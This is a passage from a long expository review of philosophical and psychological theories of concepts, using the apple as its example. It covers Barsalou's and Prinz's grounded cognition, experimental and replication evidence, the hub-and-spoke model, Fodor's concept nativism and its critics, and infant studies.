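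Prinz describes in more detail how the records are linked, and calls the whole a long-term memory network. Greenberg describes three kinds of link in Prinz's theory. Binding links join what different senses register in one object, such as the redness and sweetness of a single apple. Predicative links connect a specific representation with a more general one, as when someone classifies Granny Smiths as apples. Situational links connect apples with what usually happens to them, such as picking and peeling.

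Nobody can bring such a network to mind all at once. Prinz therefore holds that a small part of it stands in for the rest in working memory, the limited store for what a person is thinking about now, as Rice (2013) explains in *Concept Empiricism, Content, and Compositionality*. Prinz calls this stand-in a proxytype. Context determines which one a person uses. Someone looking for a ball at Yankee Stadium calls up a baseball, and someone at a Manchester United match calls up a football. A person planning a pie might call up a large cooking apple. When context gives no guidance, people use a default proxytype made of the features they have met most often.

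Proxytypes can also combine. A person asked to think of a purple apple first searches memory for one. If that fails, the person takes the default apple, replaces red with purple and gives colour the greatest possible weight. Finally, they check the result against their other knowledge. The middle step closely resembles how the modified prototypes of the 1980s handled "red apple".

### Two theses, and the difference from Locke

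Greenberg, following the philosopher Edouard Machery, reduces these theories to two theses. The format thesis is that concepts are stored in perceptual codes. The process thesis is that people think by re-enacting perceptual states and manipulating them. A theory can accept the second and reject the first. Stephen Kosslyn's 1980 theory of mental imagery, for example, holds that people build perceptual images in working memory from permanent memories that are amodal, or not in a perceptual code. On that theory, imagining an apple is a perceptual process, but it draws on stored knowledge of apples that is not perceptual.

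Locke held that anyone thinking of an apple is conscious of an idea of it. Barsalou's perceptual symbols are records of neural activity, which conscious images may or may not accompany. He can therefore allow that people who report little or no mental imagery still think perceptually. He can also answer Berkeley, who could not picture a triangle of no particular shape. Some neurons in the visual system respond to a line whatever its length, and others might respond to a corner whatever its angle. Three line neurons and three corner neurons, suitably connected, would represent triangles in general. Similarly, the neurons for an apple's roundness could be active while those for its colour were not.

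This answers Berkeley well, but a code that can omit so much looks more like a description than a picture. For Barsalou and Prinz, it counts as perceptual mainly because the perceptual systems produce and use it.

Barsalou's main theoretical argument against amodal symbols is that they are redundant. Suppose the brain translates the sight of an apple into an amodal symbol, then has to call up memories of apples to understand that symbol. The memories provide the understanding, so he asks why we should posit the symbol. He adds that amodal theories can accommodate any result after the fact but seldom predict one. His own theory is open to a similar complaint, because if simulations may be unconscious, partial and different on every occasion, it is hard to say what result would count against it.

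Because he thinks concepts reuse perception, Barsalou infers that thinkers with different perceptual systems may develop different concepts, and that this happens on a small scale between people whose colour vision differs slightly. He thinks people share concepts well enough because they have similar bodies, live in the same physical world and follow common conventions. In an unpublished study he mentions, participants described the same category very differently but almost always accepted one another's descriptions as correct. On this view, sharing APPLE is a matter of degree, and a machine with sensors unlike human senses would probably share it less than another person does.

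### What an apple is for

People also do things with apples, and some writers have thought that this practical side comes first. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an animal's surroundings offer it, whether good or bad. An apple affords gripping, biting and throwing to most adults but does not afford biting to a newborn, so an affordance depends on both the object and the body. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), Gibson argued that people perceive affordances directly, without first classifying the object. A stone can serve as a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, and someone who needs something to throw can see that it will do.

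Barsalou gives affordances a different role, as something people can discover by simulating an object. He imagines a diner who wants to hide from someone coming through the restaurant door. By simulating the newspaper and the matchbook on the table, the diner finds that only the newspaper would cover a face, even without having learned that newspapers hide faces. Similarly, someone locked out at night could work out that an apple thrown at a friend's window would rattle it without breaking it. Gibson would have rejected this explanation, because he denied that perception works through stored representations.

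Martin Heidegger argued in *Being and Time* (1927) that people's everyday dealings with things are more basic than their detached knowledge of them. A carpenter who is hammering well does not attend to the hammer as an object with a certain weight and shape, but notices these properties when it breaks or proves too heavy.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this idea to criticise the artificial intelligence of his day, in which programmers tried to write down common sense as facts and rules. From *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) onwards, he argued that no such list could capture what people know. Knowing what a chair is includes knowing how to sit on kitchen chairs, deck chairs and rocking chairs, and when it would be rude to sit. Lengthening the list makes the problem worse, because the program then needs more rules to pick out the relevant facts, and further rules for applying those rules.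 Apples roll, bruise and go brown when cut, and it is wrong to eat one from a stranger's lunch box, but a person at a picnic does not search through such facts before reaching for an apple.

Dreyfus's argument is strong against hand-written lists, but it does not show that the missing skill has to be bodily. A learner might pick up which facts matter from many examples, without written rules. Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, review cases of patients who can no longer carry out certain actions after brain damage but still know about them. They also describe people born without hands who understood and remembered hand actions as well as other people did, although one study found that such people had poorer short-term memory for actions. So a person can know that apples can be gripped without ever having gripped one. However, the people born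 without hands had watched others use theirs, and may have gained the same knowledge that way.

Barsalou has since given action and motivation a larger role. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Grounding Cognition* (Barsalou, 2020), he describes a cycle in which a person perceives something, judges how it bears on their goals, feels drawn to it or not, acts, and experiences the outcome, with each round leaving a memory. The concept of an apple would then include the appetite before a bite and the satisfaction after it. He admits that most research on simulation, including much of his own, has studied how people respond to isolated words and pictures and ignored the rest of the cycle.

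### Experiments with words, pictures and scanners

If people think with the same systems they use to perceive, then effects found in perception should also appear in thought. For example, people respond more slowly to a signal in one sense just after a signal in another. Pecher, Zeelenberg and Barsalou (2003), in *Verifying Different-modality Properties for Concepts Produces Switching Costs*, looked for the same delay in a task that used only words. Participants read the name of a thing and a property, and judged whether the thing had that property. They were slower to confirm that a blender is loud if they had just confirmed that cranberries are tart than if they had just confirmed that leaves rustle. Nobody had asked them to form images. A second experiment indicated that the delay was not merely due to associations between properties of the same sense.

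In *Sensorimotor simulations underlie conceptual representations* (2004), the same researchers showed people the word APPLE twice, with a different property each time and several other items in between. The second time, people were slower and made more errors if the two properties belonged to different senses, such as "tart" and "shiny". *Verifying Visual Properties in Sentence Verification Facilitates Picture Recognition Memory* (Pecher, Zanolie and Zeelenberg, 2007) found that people were better at recognising a picture of an object if they had earlier confirmed a visual property of it, such as that apples are shiny, rather than a non-visual one, such as tartness.

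Part of the switching delay may come from language. Louwerse and Connell (2011) showed that words for sounds tend to occur near each other in text, as do words for tastes and smells. These word statistics best explained people's fast responses, while shifts between the senses best explained their slower ones. According to *Why Language Processing Recruits Modality Specific Brain Regions*, Barsalou's later theory similarly has two systems. A quick one brings up associated words and gives only superficial information, and a slower one re-enacts experience and supplies the conceptual knowledge.

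Eiling Yee and colleagues reported in 2012 that reading "emerald" could speed up people's response to "cucumber", although the two things have little in common except being green. The effect appeared only in people who had just done a task that drew their attention to colour. This fits Barsalou's idea that people re-enact what is relevant to the occasion. It would also fit the view that people store colour facts in an amodal form, if attention can make some facts easier to retrieve than others.

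Brain imaging gives more direct evidence that sensory and motor areas take part. In 2005, Kyle Simmons, Alex Martin and Barsalou showed people pictures of appetising foods and of places. The food pictures produced more activity than the place pictures in two areas that process taste and its rewards, even though the participants tasted nothing. In 2004, Olaf Hauk and colleagues had people silently read words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The words activated parts of the motor system in or near the areas that were active when the same people moved their tongue, fingers or feet.

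According to Ostarek and Bottini, researchers now generally agree that words for actions and visible objects often activate the matching brain systems for action and perception. The evidence for motor areas is less consistent. A pooled analysis they cite of brain-scanning studies found that action concepts regularly activated areas sensitive to visual motion, but not the motor areas.

### A failed replication, and the order of events

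One of the best-known results in the field, the action-sentence compatibility effect, has not held up. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002 that people judging whether a sentence made sense responded faster if the movement needed to answer matched the movement described. Someone who read "Open the drawer" was quicker to answer by moving a hand towards the body than away from it. The effect seemed to extend to abstract transfers, such as one person telling another a story. Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025) point out in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* that researchers cited the effect in support of several theories.

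Richard Morey, Kaschak, Glenberg and others later tested one version of the effect in 18 laboratories, after registering their plan. No laboratory found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero. The result removes a main piece of evidence that understanding a sentence prepares the matching movement, but it has little bearing on taste or sight.

Other findings have replicated better. In one standard task, people read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky and then decide whether a pictured object was in the sentence. They answer faster if the eagle in the picture has its wings spread. *Revisiting Mental Simulation in Language Comprehension* (2012) reproduced this advantage in its two web-based experiments on shape. Two more experiments found a weaker advantage for matching orientation. For colour, people answered faster when the picture matched the sentence, the opposite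 of what the original studies found.

Barsalou accepts that the action-sentence effect and a facial mimicry effect have failed to replicate, but stresses that the effects that do replicate often depend heavily on context. That may be true, but it supports the theory only if researchers say beforehand which contexts should produce an effect.

Even if the effect were reliable, it would not show what the sensory activity does. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza made this point in 2008 with the example of Pavlov's dog, which salivates when it hears a bell. We don't conclude that the dog recognises the bell by salivating. Similarly, a person might understand the word "apple" through an amodal concept, and activity might then spread to connected taste areas. Mahon and Caramazza proposed that concepts are not themselves sensory, but that they interact with the senses and would be impoverished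 without them.

To find out whether the sensory system contributes to a judgement, researchers have to test what happens to the judgement when that system cannot work normally. The timing of sensory activity would not settle the question, because early activity in the taste areas could be a by-product, and late activity could still contribute to a judgement that takes a second to make.

### What would count as causal evidence

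Ostarek and Bottini's test is whether simulation is functionally relevant to a task, meaning that people do measurably worse when they cannot simulate properly. They distinguish three hypotheses: simulation might be strictly necessary, so that nobody could think with concepts without it; it might be unnecessary but useful when it occurs; or it might be neither necessary nor useful. The eagle experiment cannot decide between them, because a person who stored the shape of a flying eagle as an amodal fact would also respond faster to the matching picture.

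If this view is right, damage to a sensory or motor system should impair the concepts that depend on it. Many studies have found that people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, have particular difficulty with action words. But many of those studies compared verbs with nouns, which differ in other ways too, and a preregistered study with carefully matched materials found no such difficulty. Brain damage also tends to be widespread, which makes it hard to trace a difficulty to one system. In healthy people, magnetic stimulation of the motor areas has sped up responses to action words in some studies, slowed them in others and made no difference in others.

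Ostarek and Bottini put more trust in experiments that occupy a sensory system with something meaningless while a person thinks. Pierce Edmiston and Gary Lupyan had people answer questions with visual noise on the screen. The noise made them worse at confirming visual facts, such as that a table is round, but not at confirming that a table is furniture. A meaningless pattern is unlikely to disturb an amodal concept, so the interference probably occurred in vision.

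Two larger experiments in a 2020 study by Charles Davis and colleagues provide similar evidence. In one, 205 people judged whether words named living things while doing a visual task with nonsense shapes. The task interfered more with judgements about things people have more visual experience with. In the other, 198 people made the same judgements while doing a manual task, which interfered more with judgements about things people handle more. Both tasks should interfere with judgements about a word like "apple", which names something people often see and hold.

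From such results, Ostarek and Bottini conclude that simulation contributes to conceptual thought, at least when a person needs visual information. They also conclude that it is not strictly necessary, chiefly because some people born blind know a good deal about colour, which leaves the middle hypothesis. The results are not enough to show that concepts consist entirely of perceptual records, because simulation could help people think of apples without being part of the concept. The experiments also mostly concern single words. When Ostarek and colleagues added visual noise to the eagle task, the advantage for matching pictures did not reliably shrink, so that much-cited effect may not depend on visual simulation.

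### Truth, anger and other things without a taste

APPLE is an easy case for these theories. TRUTH is harder because it has no look or taste, and even FURNITURE covers things with few visible features in common. Barsalou's reply relies on his broad notion of perception. He considers someone who hears that there is an apple on the table. The hearer simulates the scene, looks at the table and notices that the simulation matches what is there. On his account, a person comes to represent truth by attending to such matches on many occasions and ignoring what was on the table.

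This explains quite well how a child might learn what it is to check a statement. It explains truth less well, because the match can succeed even when the apple is wax, and a statement about how many apples an orchard bore in 1300 may be true even though nobody can compare it with anything.

The concept of anger suits the approach better. Some linguists have proposed that people understand anger through metaphor, as hot liquid bursting out of a container. Barsalou objects that someone who knew only this would hardly know what anger is. People also know anger directly, from noticing that something has blocked a goal, having an intense feeling, and wanting to retaliate or remove the obstacle.

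More recently, Banks, Borghi and colleagues (2023), in their *Consensus Paper*, add emotion, sensations from inside the body, language and social interaction to the experiences that could support abstract concepts. People typically learn abstract words later than concrete ones and through verbal explanation, and they report needing other people's help to understand them. Even the concept NOT may involve the motor system. In experiments that Banks and colleagues review, people took longer to stop a movement they had begun when they were reading a negative sentence, which may mean that understanding "not" uses some of the same processes as stopping an action.

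Adding language to the list changes the theory, however. If people can understand DEMOCRACY largely through words and conversation, perceptual re-enactment is no longer the only basis for concepts, and its defenders have to explain why words could not also contribute more to understanding APPLE. Barsalou replies that linguistic forms alone have never explained what abstract concepts mean, and that calling these concepts amodal explains nothing either. He challenges his critics to produce any theory that explains them satisfactorily.

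### Which apples a re-enacted apple is about

Someone who thinks that apples are expensive may re-enact a red apple, but the thought is about all apples, including green ones. Barsalou agrees that resemblance cannot explain this. An exact model of the Empire State Building, placed on a map of the United States, could stand for the whole of New York. A number assigned to the building in a city register would stand for the building without resembling it. What a symbol is about depends on further facts, such as its causes and the context in which someone uses it. In "the apple on my desk", for example, the location narrows the candidates, and a simulated apple helps the hearer pick the right one.

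Prinz gives a more definite rule, under which a proxytype is about apples if apples reliably cause it to occur and an apple caused it to form. The second condition rules out wax apples, which may trigger the same representation but did not cause it to form.

Rice objects that most proxytypes are too narrow to meet the first condition. He imagines Alice, who has only met Great Danes. Her representations of dogs would probably not respond to a Chihuahua, so by Prinz's rule they are about Great Danes rather than dogs. A person who knows several breeds has the same problem, because each of their proxytypes responds to different dogs and so is about something different. Likewise, a proxytype for apples might respond to large red ones but not to a small brown russet. Default proxytypes are also too narrow, since they leave out unusual members by design.

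A defender can reply that the stand-in gets its content from the network it is connected to. Greenberg reads Prinz this way: the same collie could stand for DOG, BORDER COLLIE or ANIMAL, depending on its network at the time. Barsalou says something similar about simulators, as Hume had about habits of recall. The reply explains why a red apple can serve in a thought about green ones. But it must still explain how the network itself is about apples, and about all of them, when a network can be as limited as Alice's, which contains only Great Danes.

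It also weakens one of the theory's claimed advantages over amodal theories. If causes and context determine what a perceptual symbol is about, they could do the same for an amodal one, as they do in Fodor's account of how a word-like symbol comes to mean *dog*. Barsalou concedes that both kinds of symbol need this help and that neither has an advantage, except that a perceptual symbol's resemblance to an object can guide a thinker to the right one.

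### A hub with spokes

Many researchers now combine the two kinds of representation. Karalyn Patterson, Timothy Rogers, Matthew Lambon Ralph and others developed the best-known proposal, the hub-and-spoke model. The spokes are the brain areas for sight, sound, taste, movement and speech. The hub connects with all the spokes and lies in the anterior temporal lobes, at the front of the brain's lower sides.

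A hub helps because no single sense groups things the way people's concepts do. An apple is shaped more like a cricket ball than a banana, but people use it more like a banana. A learner with only separate records from each sense, linked in pairs, would find it hard to tell which similarities matter for which things. A hub that receives all the records at once can learn their combinations and place apples near bananas although they look different. The hub uses a code that isn't specific to any one sense, which it learns from the input of the senses.

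The main evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease that progressively destroys the anterior temporal lobes. In its earlier stages, patients speak fluently and remember recent events fairly well, but they lose their knowledge of what things are. The loss affects both living things and tools, and it appears in tests that use words, pictures, sounds or smells. Damage to one sensory system would be unlikely to cause so broad a loss.

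Many of the patients can copy a drawing of a duck while it is in front of them, but when they draw it from memory a little later, some give it four legs. They remember what is typical of animals but not what is particular to ducks. In 2010 Lambon Ralph and colleagues asked patients to pick out the members of various categories. The patients tended to reject unusual members and accept non-members that looked like typical ones. A patient who sorted apples this way might reject a russet and accept something round and red that was not an apple.

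Magnetic stimulation supports the division between hub and spokes. Gorana Pobric and colleagues reported in 2010 that disrupting the anterior temporal lobe in healthy people slowed their naming of all kinds of things. Disrupting a region further back that is involved in handling objects slowed their naming only of things people handle.

These findings count against the view that concepts are only linked sensory records, because the patients can still see a duck well enough to copy it. But they do not show that the hub holds an amodal concept. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that such areas work more like an index, storing instructions for reconstructing experiences elsewhere in the brain rather than the experiences themselves. Someone who had lost the index would also be unable to find the sensory records that belong with ducks, even if those records were all intact.

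### Where the dispute stood in 2025

Barsalou's tone has softened. In *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* (Barsalou, 2016), he counted several theories of amodal symbols among the dead ends. By 2020 he considered it an open question whether amodal symbols accompany simulations, and he allowed that words might play a central part. He still thought evidence was growing that simulation plays a causal role.

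Friedrich and colleagues, who favour grounded cognition, judged in 2025 that the field had reached an impasse. They noted that its two leading theories date from 1980 and 1999, and that recent papers still describe the approach much as papers did ten or fifteen years before. In their view, the founders specified mechanisms in too much detail before anyone had established the basic facts, and experimenters then collected striking effects without testing the theories against each other. They propose keeping only the assumptions that people represent concepts by reactivating the mental states they had when they experienced the thing, and that people represent abstract concepts by borrowing from concrete ones. They also report that hybrid views, which accept both grounded and amodal formats, are now the most widely held.

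The remaining disagreement is about whether the amodal part could work alone. In a study by Philipp Kuhnke and colleagues that Barsalou discusses, people thought about the sounds of things or the actions that go with them. Both the matching sensory or motor areas and the association areas that connect them became active. Barsalou points out that this doesn't show which areas produced the answers, or whether people could have answered using the association areas alone.

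## The view that experience does not build basic concepts

Barsalou and Prinz disagree with Locke about what the mental representation of an apple consists of, but all three think that encounters with apples supply the material for the concept APPLE. Rationalists hold instead that the mind brings much of its own structure to learning, and that encounters with apples do something other than supply the parts of the concept. Psychologists usually call this position nativism.

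One reason for this view is that many concepts seem to have no perceptual parts. Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, says it is impossible to express the meanings of most words, including "cause", "seven", "gold" and "dog", in perceptual terms. Even apples, which have a characteristic look and taste, are hard to define by a list of looks and tastes that covers every apple, from a russet to a crab apple, and excludes everything else.

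Jerry Fodor drew a much stronger conclusion, that nobody learns any concept at all.

### Fodor's argument against learning concepts

Fodor first set out the argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and kept revising it for three decades. Applied to apples, the final version runs as follows:

1. To learn a concept, a person must form a hypothesis about what it applies to and test it against experience.
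2. For APPLE, the correct hypothesis is that the concept applies to things that are apples.
3. Nobody can consider this hypothesis without thinking of things as apples.
4. Anyone who can think of things as apples already has the concept APPLE.
5. So nobody can learn the concept APPLE.

Fodor accepted that people might acquire a concept from a pill or a knock on the head, but that would not be learning. Learning a concept requires evidence from experience about what the concept applies to, and he thought experience could provide that evidence only through hypothesis testing.

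A small calculation illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a child wonders what "apple" means and gives a probability of 0.5 to red things, 0.4 to round things and 0.1 to apples. Bayes' rule says how evidence *e* should change the probability of each hypothesis *h*:

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) · P(*h*) / P(*e*)

Her father calls a green apple an "apple", which rules out red things. If the other two hypotheses fit what he said equally well, the probability of round things rises to 0.8 and that of apples to 0.2. He then says that a ball is not an apple, which leaves only apples. The child has found out what the word means, but apples were among her hypotheses from the start. If she had given them a probability of 0, no evidence could have raised it, because the rule multiplies by the starting value. Rule and Piantadosi (2025) explain in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* that, for Fodor, such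 a process only changes beliefs about concepts a person already has.

Earlier versions of the argument made an exception for concepts with parts. A person who has GREEN and APPLE can combine them and test whether a new word means GREEN APPLE. Fodor thought this exception covered very little, because he could find hardly any ordinary words with definitions. In *Radical Concept Nativism*, Laurence and Margolis (2002) discuss his example of the verb "paint". It can't mean covering something with paint, since someone who kicks over a bucket and covers their shoes has not painted them. Adding that the person must do it on purpose doesn't fix the definition, because Michelangelo covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint on purpose, but he was painting a picture on it, not painting the ceiling.

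Fodor also rejected prototypes as the missing structure, because they combine badly in cases such as "pet fish". He concluded that almost every concept expressed by a single word is primitive (not made of simpler concepts) and therefore innate. An adult who knows 60,000 words would have at least 60,000 innate concepts, including CARBURETTOR.

Fodor later decided that even concepts with parts are not learned. In *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005), the transcript of a symposium, he gave the example of BACHELOR. If a bachelor is an unmarried man, then learning the concept means testing a hypothesis about unmarried men, and anyone who can think about unmarried men already has the concept. He added that "unlearned" need not mean "innate". A duckling that imprints on the first moving thing it sees acquires something from experience without testing a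 hypothesis, and people might acquire concepts in a similar way.

Fodor did not think the argument was very original. Hume had already assumed that people do not learn their simplest ideas by combining others, and he and Fodor differed mainly over how many concepts are simple. Fodor thought psychologists had missed the problem because they equated having a concept with being able to sort things. On that view, a child who cannot yet tell apples from pears lacks the concept APPLE and gains it through practice. Fodor replied that people sort apples by thinking about which things are apples, so they need the concept first. His argument therefore has much less force for anyone who thinks a concept is an ability.

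### Where critics think the argument goes wrong

Many philosophers simply rejected the conclusion. Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have given people the concept of a carburettor before carburettors existed. Laurence and Margolis point out that this objection gives a reason to think the argument contains a mistake but does not show where the mistake is.

Some critics deny that all learning is hypothesis testing. Jerry Samet and Owen Flanagan noted that a person can learn to avoid a food after getting sick once, or learn to swing a golf club, without testing any hypothesis. These are real cases of learning, but neither critic explained how someone could acquire a concept like APPLE that way.

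Other critics accept hypothesis testing but deny that it is circular. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, describe a student who has missed a class on a complicated Scottish country dance. She watches the others and makes several wrong guesses about the order of the steps. She then notices that she has left out one move and knows at once that this was her only remaining mistake. She puts together the complete concept of the dance only after this, so she did not need the concept to test it. This is a convincing counterexample to the claim that nobody can learn any concept, but it works because she already understood the parts of the dance. It does not explain how someone could learn APPLE if that concept is primitive.

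Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, denies that a learner who considers a hypothesis must already have had the concept it uses. A novice can hit a bullseye by luck without having had the ability to hit it beforehand. Many cognitive scientists think that minds produce hypotheses partly by random sampling, so a learner might also arrive at a thought by luck and keep it because the evidence supports it. That would explain how a person gains a new concept, but not how a mind could come to have thoughts that its sampling process could never have produced.

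Carey thinks people can learn new primitive concepts, and her main example is number. Small children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" before they know what the words mean, so at first the words are only placeholders in a fixed order. Children can also keep track of very small sets without counting, and they gradually match the first few words to sets of one, two and three. Then they notice that the next word in the list always goes with a set that has one more member. This lets them understand "seven", which none of their earlier representations could express. Carey calls this process bootstrapping.

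Georges Rey objects that children must already have been able to express the number concepts, or they could not have drawn the right analogy between the list and the sets. In his view, bootstrapping expands the range of concepts a child can use, but not the range the child's mind could express in principle. Rule and Piantadosi reply that this makes "innate" nearly meaningless, because any concept a child could ever reach would count as one the child had all along. They also note that Carey does not say exactly which analogies children can consider, which makes Rey's objection hard to assess.

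Rule and Piantadosi concede Fodor's point about what minds can express in principle. Writing a new program in Python does not allow Python to express something it could not express before. They think human minds are probably already so powerful that learning cannot add to what they can express in principle. But people have limited memory and time. A programmer who defines a useful function can then write programs that would otherwise be too long to manage, and a person who learns a concept can likewise have thoughts that were previously out of reach in practice. Rule and Piantadosi also reject the claims that most concepts lack inner structure and that a person either has a concept or does not.

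### A concept with no parts

Fodor's own account of concepts is called atomism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, atomists hold that a concept's content comes from its relation to the world, not from its relations to other concepts. In a passage that Stainton and Viger (2000) quote, Fodor says that having one concept never requires having any other. A person could therefore have the concept APPLE without having FRUIT, RED or SEED.

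The link that gives APPLE its content is a causal law. On Fodor's theory, APPLE is about apples if two conditions hold:

- It is a law that apples cause APPLE to occur in the thinker's mind.
- Anything else that causes APPLE to occur does so only because apples do, and apples would still cause it if the other thing did not.

The second condition allows for mistakes. A wax apple makes a guest think "apple" only because real apples do, but real apples would still make people think "apple" if nobody had ever made a wax one. Fodor calls this one-way dependence "asymmetric dependence", and it makes the guest's thought a mistaken thought about apples instead of a correct thought about apples and wax apples.

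Experience still has a role on this view, because something has to explain why apples cause the concept APPLE to occur. Margolis calls whatever does so a sustaining mechanism. A fruit grower might recognise apples by their leaves and smell, a person born blind by their shape and firmness, and someone else by asking a greengrocer. All three have the same concept because each mechanism connects them to the same fruit. Their knowledge of apples maintains this connection but is not part of the concept.

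This gives atomism a simple answer to the problem that troubled Locke, whose observers of gold each ended up with a different idea of it. However, the theory may make concepts too easy to share. Khalidi's imagined speaker, who thinks apples are brown and grow underground, would have the concept APPLE as long as the right causal link was somehow in place. Laurence and Margolis acknowledge that, on Fodor's theory, people can have a concept however misinformed they are. They also say that every existing theory of content, including Fodor's, has serious problems.

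### How someone could acquire a concept with no parts

Laurence and Margolis argue that Fodor's theory of content solves his own puzzle. If having the concept APPLE means being connected to apples in the right way, then a person can acquire it by becoming connected to them in that way, without building it out of other concepts or testing a hypothesis that already contains it.

Their account, which Margolis first developed in the 1990s, describes how this could happen with a natural kind such as dogs. It carries over to apples fairly easily:

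1. A child meets an unfamiliar thing that seems to belong to a natural kind, perhaps because she hears a new noun for it.
2. She creates a new mental symbol for it, which has no parts.
3. She stores information with the symbol, giving priority to shape and adding colour, smell and so on. Margolis calls such a collection of telling signs a kind syndrome.
4. She also assumes that members of the kind share some hidden property, so she is ready to withdraw the symbol from things that only look right.
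5. The stored signs and this assumption together make the symbol respond to apples in the way Fodor's theory requires.

The symbol has no meaning until these links are in place, so the child does not start out with the concept APPLE. Laurence and Margolis count this as learning because the child collects information about the kind and uses it to control the symbol.

They cite experiments suggesting that small children have the biases the account needs. Nancy Soja, Carey and Elizabeth Spelke showed children aged two and a half a new object, such as a T-shaped piece of brass pipe, and called it "my blicket". When asked for the blicket, the children strongly preferred a T made of another material to broken pieces of the original material. When shown a substance instead of an object, they preferred the same material in a different shape. In experiments by Barbara Landau and colleagues, three-year-olds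 who had learned a new noun for an object applied it to 95% of objects with the same shape and 60% of objects with a different one, so shape influenced their choices but did not fully determine them.

None of this shows that the biases are innate. By two and a half, children know many words for solid objects, and most of those words name things of a similar shape, so children could have learned to attend to shape. An empiricist could also accept nearly all of this account, since the child encounters apples, stores information about them and uses it to recognise others. The remaining dispute is over whether the stored information is part of the concept or only supports it.

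In 2008, Fodor accepted that people learn a stereotype of apples from experience, but he denied that the stereotype is the concept. He suggested that once the stereotype is close enough, the brain locks on to the property of being an apple through a biological process that involves no reasoning. He said very little about how this would work.

### The nature beneath the skin

The assumption of a hidden nature is central to another theory of concepts, which psychologists call the theory theory. It holds that concepts work like the terms of a scientific theory. On this view, people think of an apple as having something inside it that makes it an apple and causes its look and taste, even if they don't know what it is. A gardener might say that an apple is an apple because of the tree it grew on, while a biologist might say it is because of its genes.

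In studies published in 1989, Frank Keil tested how children think about hidden natures. In one story, doctors dyed a raccoon black, gave it a white stripe and put a sac of smelly liquid inside it, so that it looked and smelled like a skunk. Children of nine or ten mostly said it was still a raccoon. Many five-year-olds said it had become a skunk, although children of that age were much less willing to say so when the animal was only wearing a costume. But the children generally accepted that a manufactured object could change kind, such as a coffee pot becoming a bird feeder.

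If someone painted an apple orange and pricked its skin until it passed for an orange, a model that compares looks would put it among the oranges. A ten-year-old who had watched would presumably still call it an apple and expect to find a core inside instead of segments. The theory theory can explain why the inside matters more than the skin, which similarity models left unexplained in the case of the wax apple.

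Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman tested this directly in 1991. They showed four- and five-year-olds realistic drawings and asked them to imagine changes to the things shown. For example, they asked whether a dog would still be a dog, and could still do what dogs do, if someone took out its blood and bones and left only the fur, or if someone took off the fur instead. The children gave the answers adults would give between 65% and 93% of the time, depending on the type of question. They treated the insides as more important than the outside for things like dogs, but not for containers such as jars.

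These results are a serious problem for any theory on which people classify only by appearance. They are weaker evidence about where the assumption of a hidden nature comes from. A child who has cut open fruit, planted seeds and asked adults what things "really" are has had plenty of chances to learn it, and the change between ages five and ten in Keil's studies suggests that something develops. The theory theory also shares a difficulty with Locke's account. If a concept gets its content from a person's whole theory of a subject, people with different beliefs about apples may not share the concept APPLE. Philosophers developed atomism partly to avoid this result.

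### What infants seem to know

Infants offer a better test of what comes before learning, because they have had less time to learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* gives the general argument that knowledge must be innate if children have it before they could plausibly have had the experiences needed to learn it. Researchers cannot ask infants questions, so they usually measure how long infants look at things, assuming that infants look longer at what is new or unexpected.

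In 1983, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once the infants lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests that they had taken the rod to be one object. But when Alan Slater and colleagues ran a similar test in 1990, newborns looked longer at the whole rod. The ability to see a partly hidden rod as one object may therefore depend on experience during the first months or on the visual system maturing, and we cannot determine which from looking times alone.

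Infants seem to acquire concepts of kinds later than the concept of an object. In 1996 Fei Xu and Carey showed infants two different toys, such as a duck and a truck, which came out from behind a screen one at a time and went back. An adult would conclude that there were two toys behind the screen. When the screen came down to show only one toy, twelve-month-olds looked longer than they otherwise would have, but ten-month-olds did not. The ten-month-olds did expect two toys if they had seen both at once at the start. They could keep track of two objects by where they were, but apparently not by what kind of thing they were.

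The psychologist Jean Mandler thinks infants begin with very broad concepts. *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* records her saying at the 2005 symposium with Fodor that a seven-month-old who looks at a dog thinks ANIMAL. The more specific concept DOG takes many more months to form. Children's first names for things are often words like "dog" and "chair", which is compatible with her view because children form concepts before they talk. She proposed that infants start with about sixteen innate primitives, mostly about space and movement, such as containment, contact and paths. A mechanism that needs no hypotheses turns what infants see into simpler descriptions in these terms. An animal, for example, is something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance.

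On Mandler's account, children acquire the concept RED late, although Locke would have counted it among the simplest ideas. She noted that children can be three before they make much progress with colour. If she is right, people do not build their early concepts out of colours and tastes. An infant would probably think of an apple first as a thing that does not move by itself, and only much later as red. However, an infant without a concept of red can still see and remember it, so the finding counts against Locke's order of learning more than against Barsalou's view that memories of red apples go into the later concept.

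### Seven arguments, and an empiricist reply

Laurence and Margolis bring evidence of this kind together in *The Building Blocks of Thought*. They defend the view that many concepts, in many areas of thought, are either innate or come from specialised learning mechanisms. The book offers seven arguments, which Laurence and Margolis treat as a joint case that their view explains the evidence best:

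- Early development: some abilities appear in infants very early.
- Animals: other species seem to have some of the same abilities.
- Universality: some concepts appear in every known culture.
- Initial representational access: a learner has to be able to represent a subject at all before gathering evidence about it. For example, nobody could learn what other people believe without first being able to think of them as having minds.
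- Neural wiring: the brain's organisation seems to limit how far experience can reshape it.
- Prepared learning: animals learn some things much more easily than others. Rats, for instance, readily connect sickness with a taste but not with a flash of light.
- Cognitive and behavioural quirks: people show odd patterns of thought that general-purpose learning would not lead us to expect.

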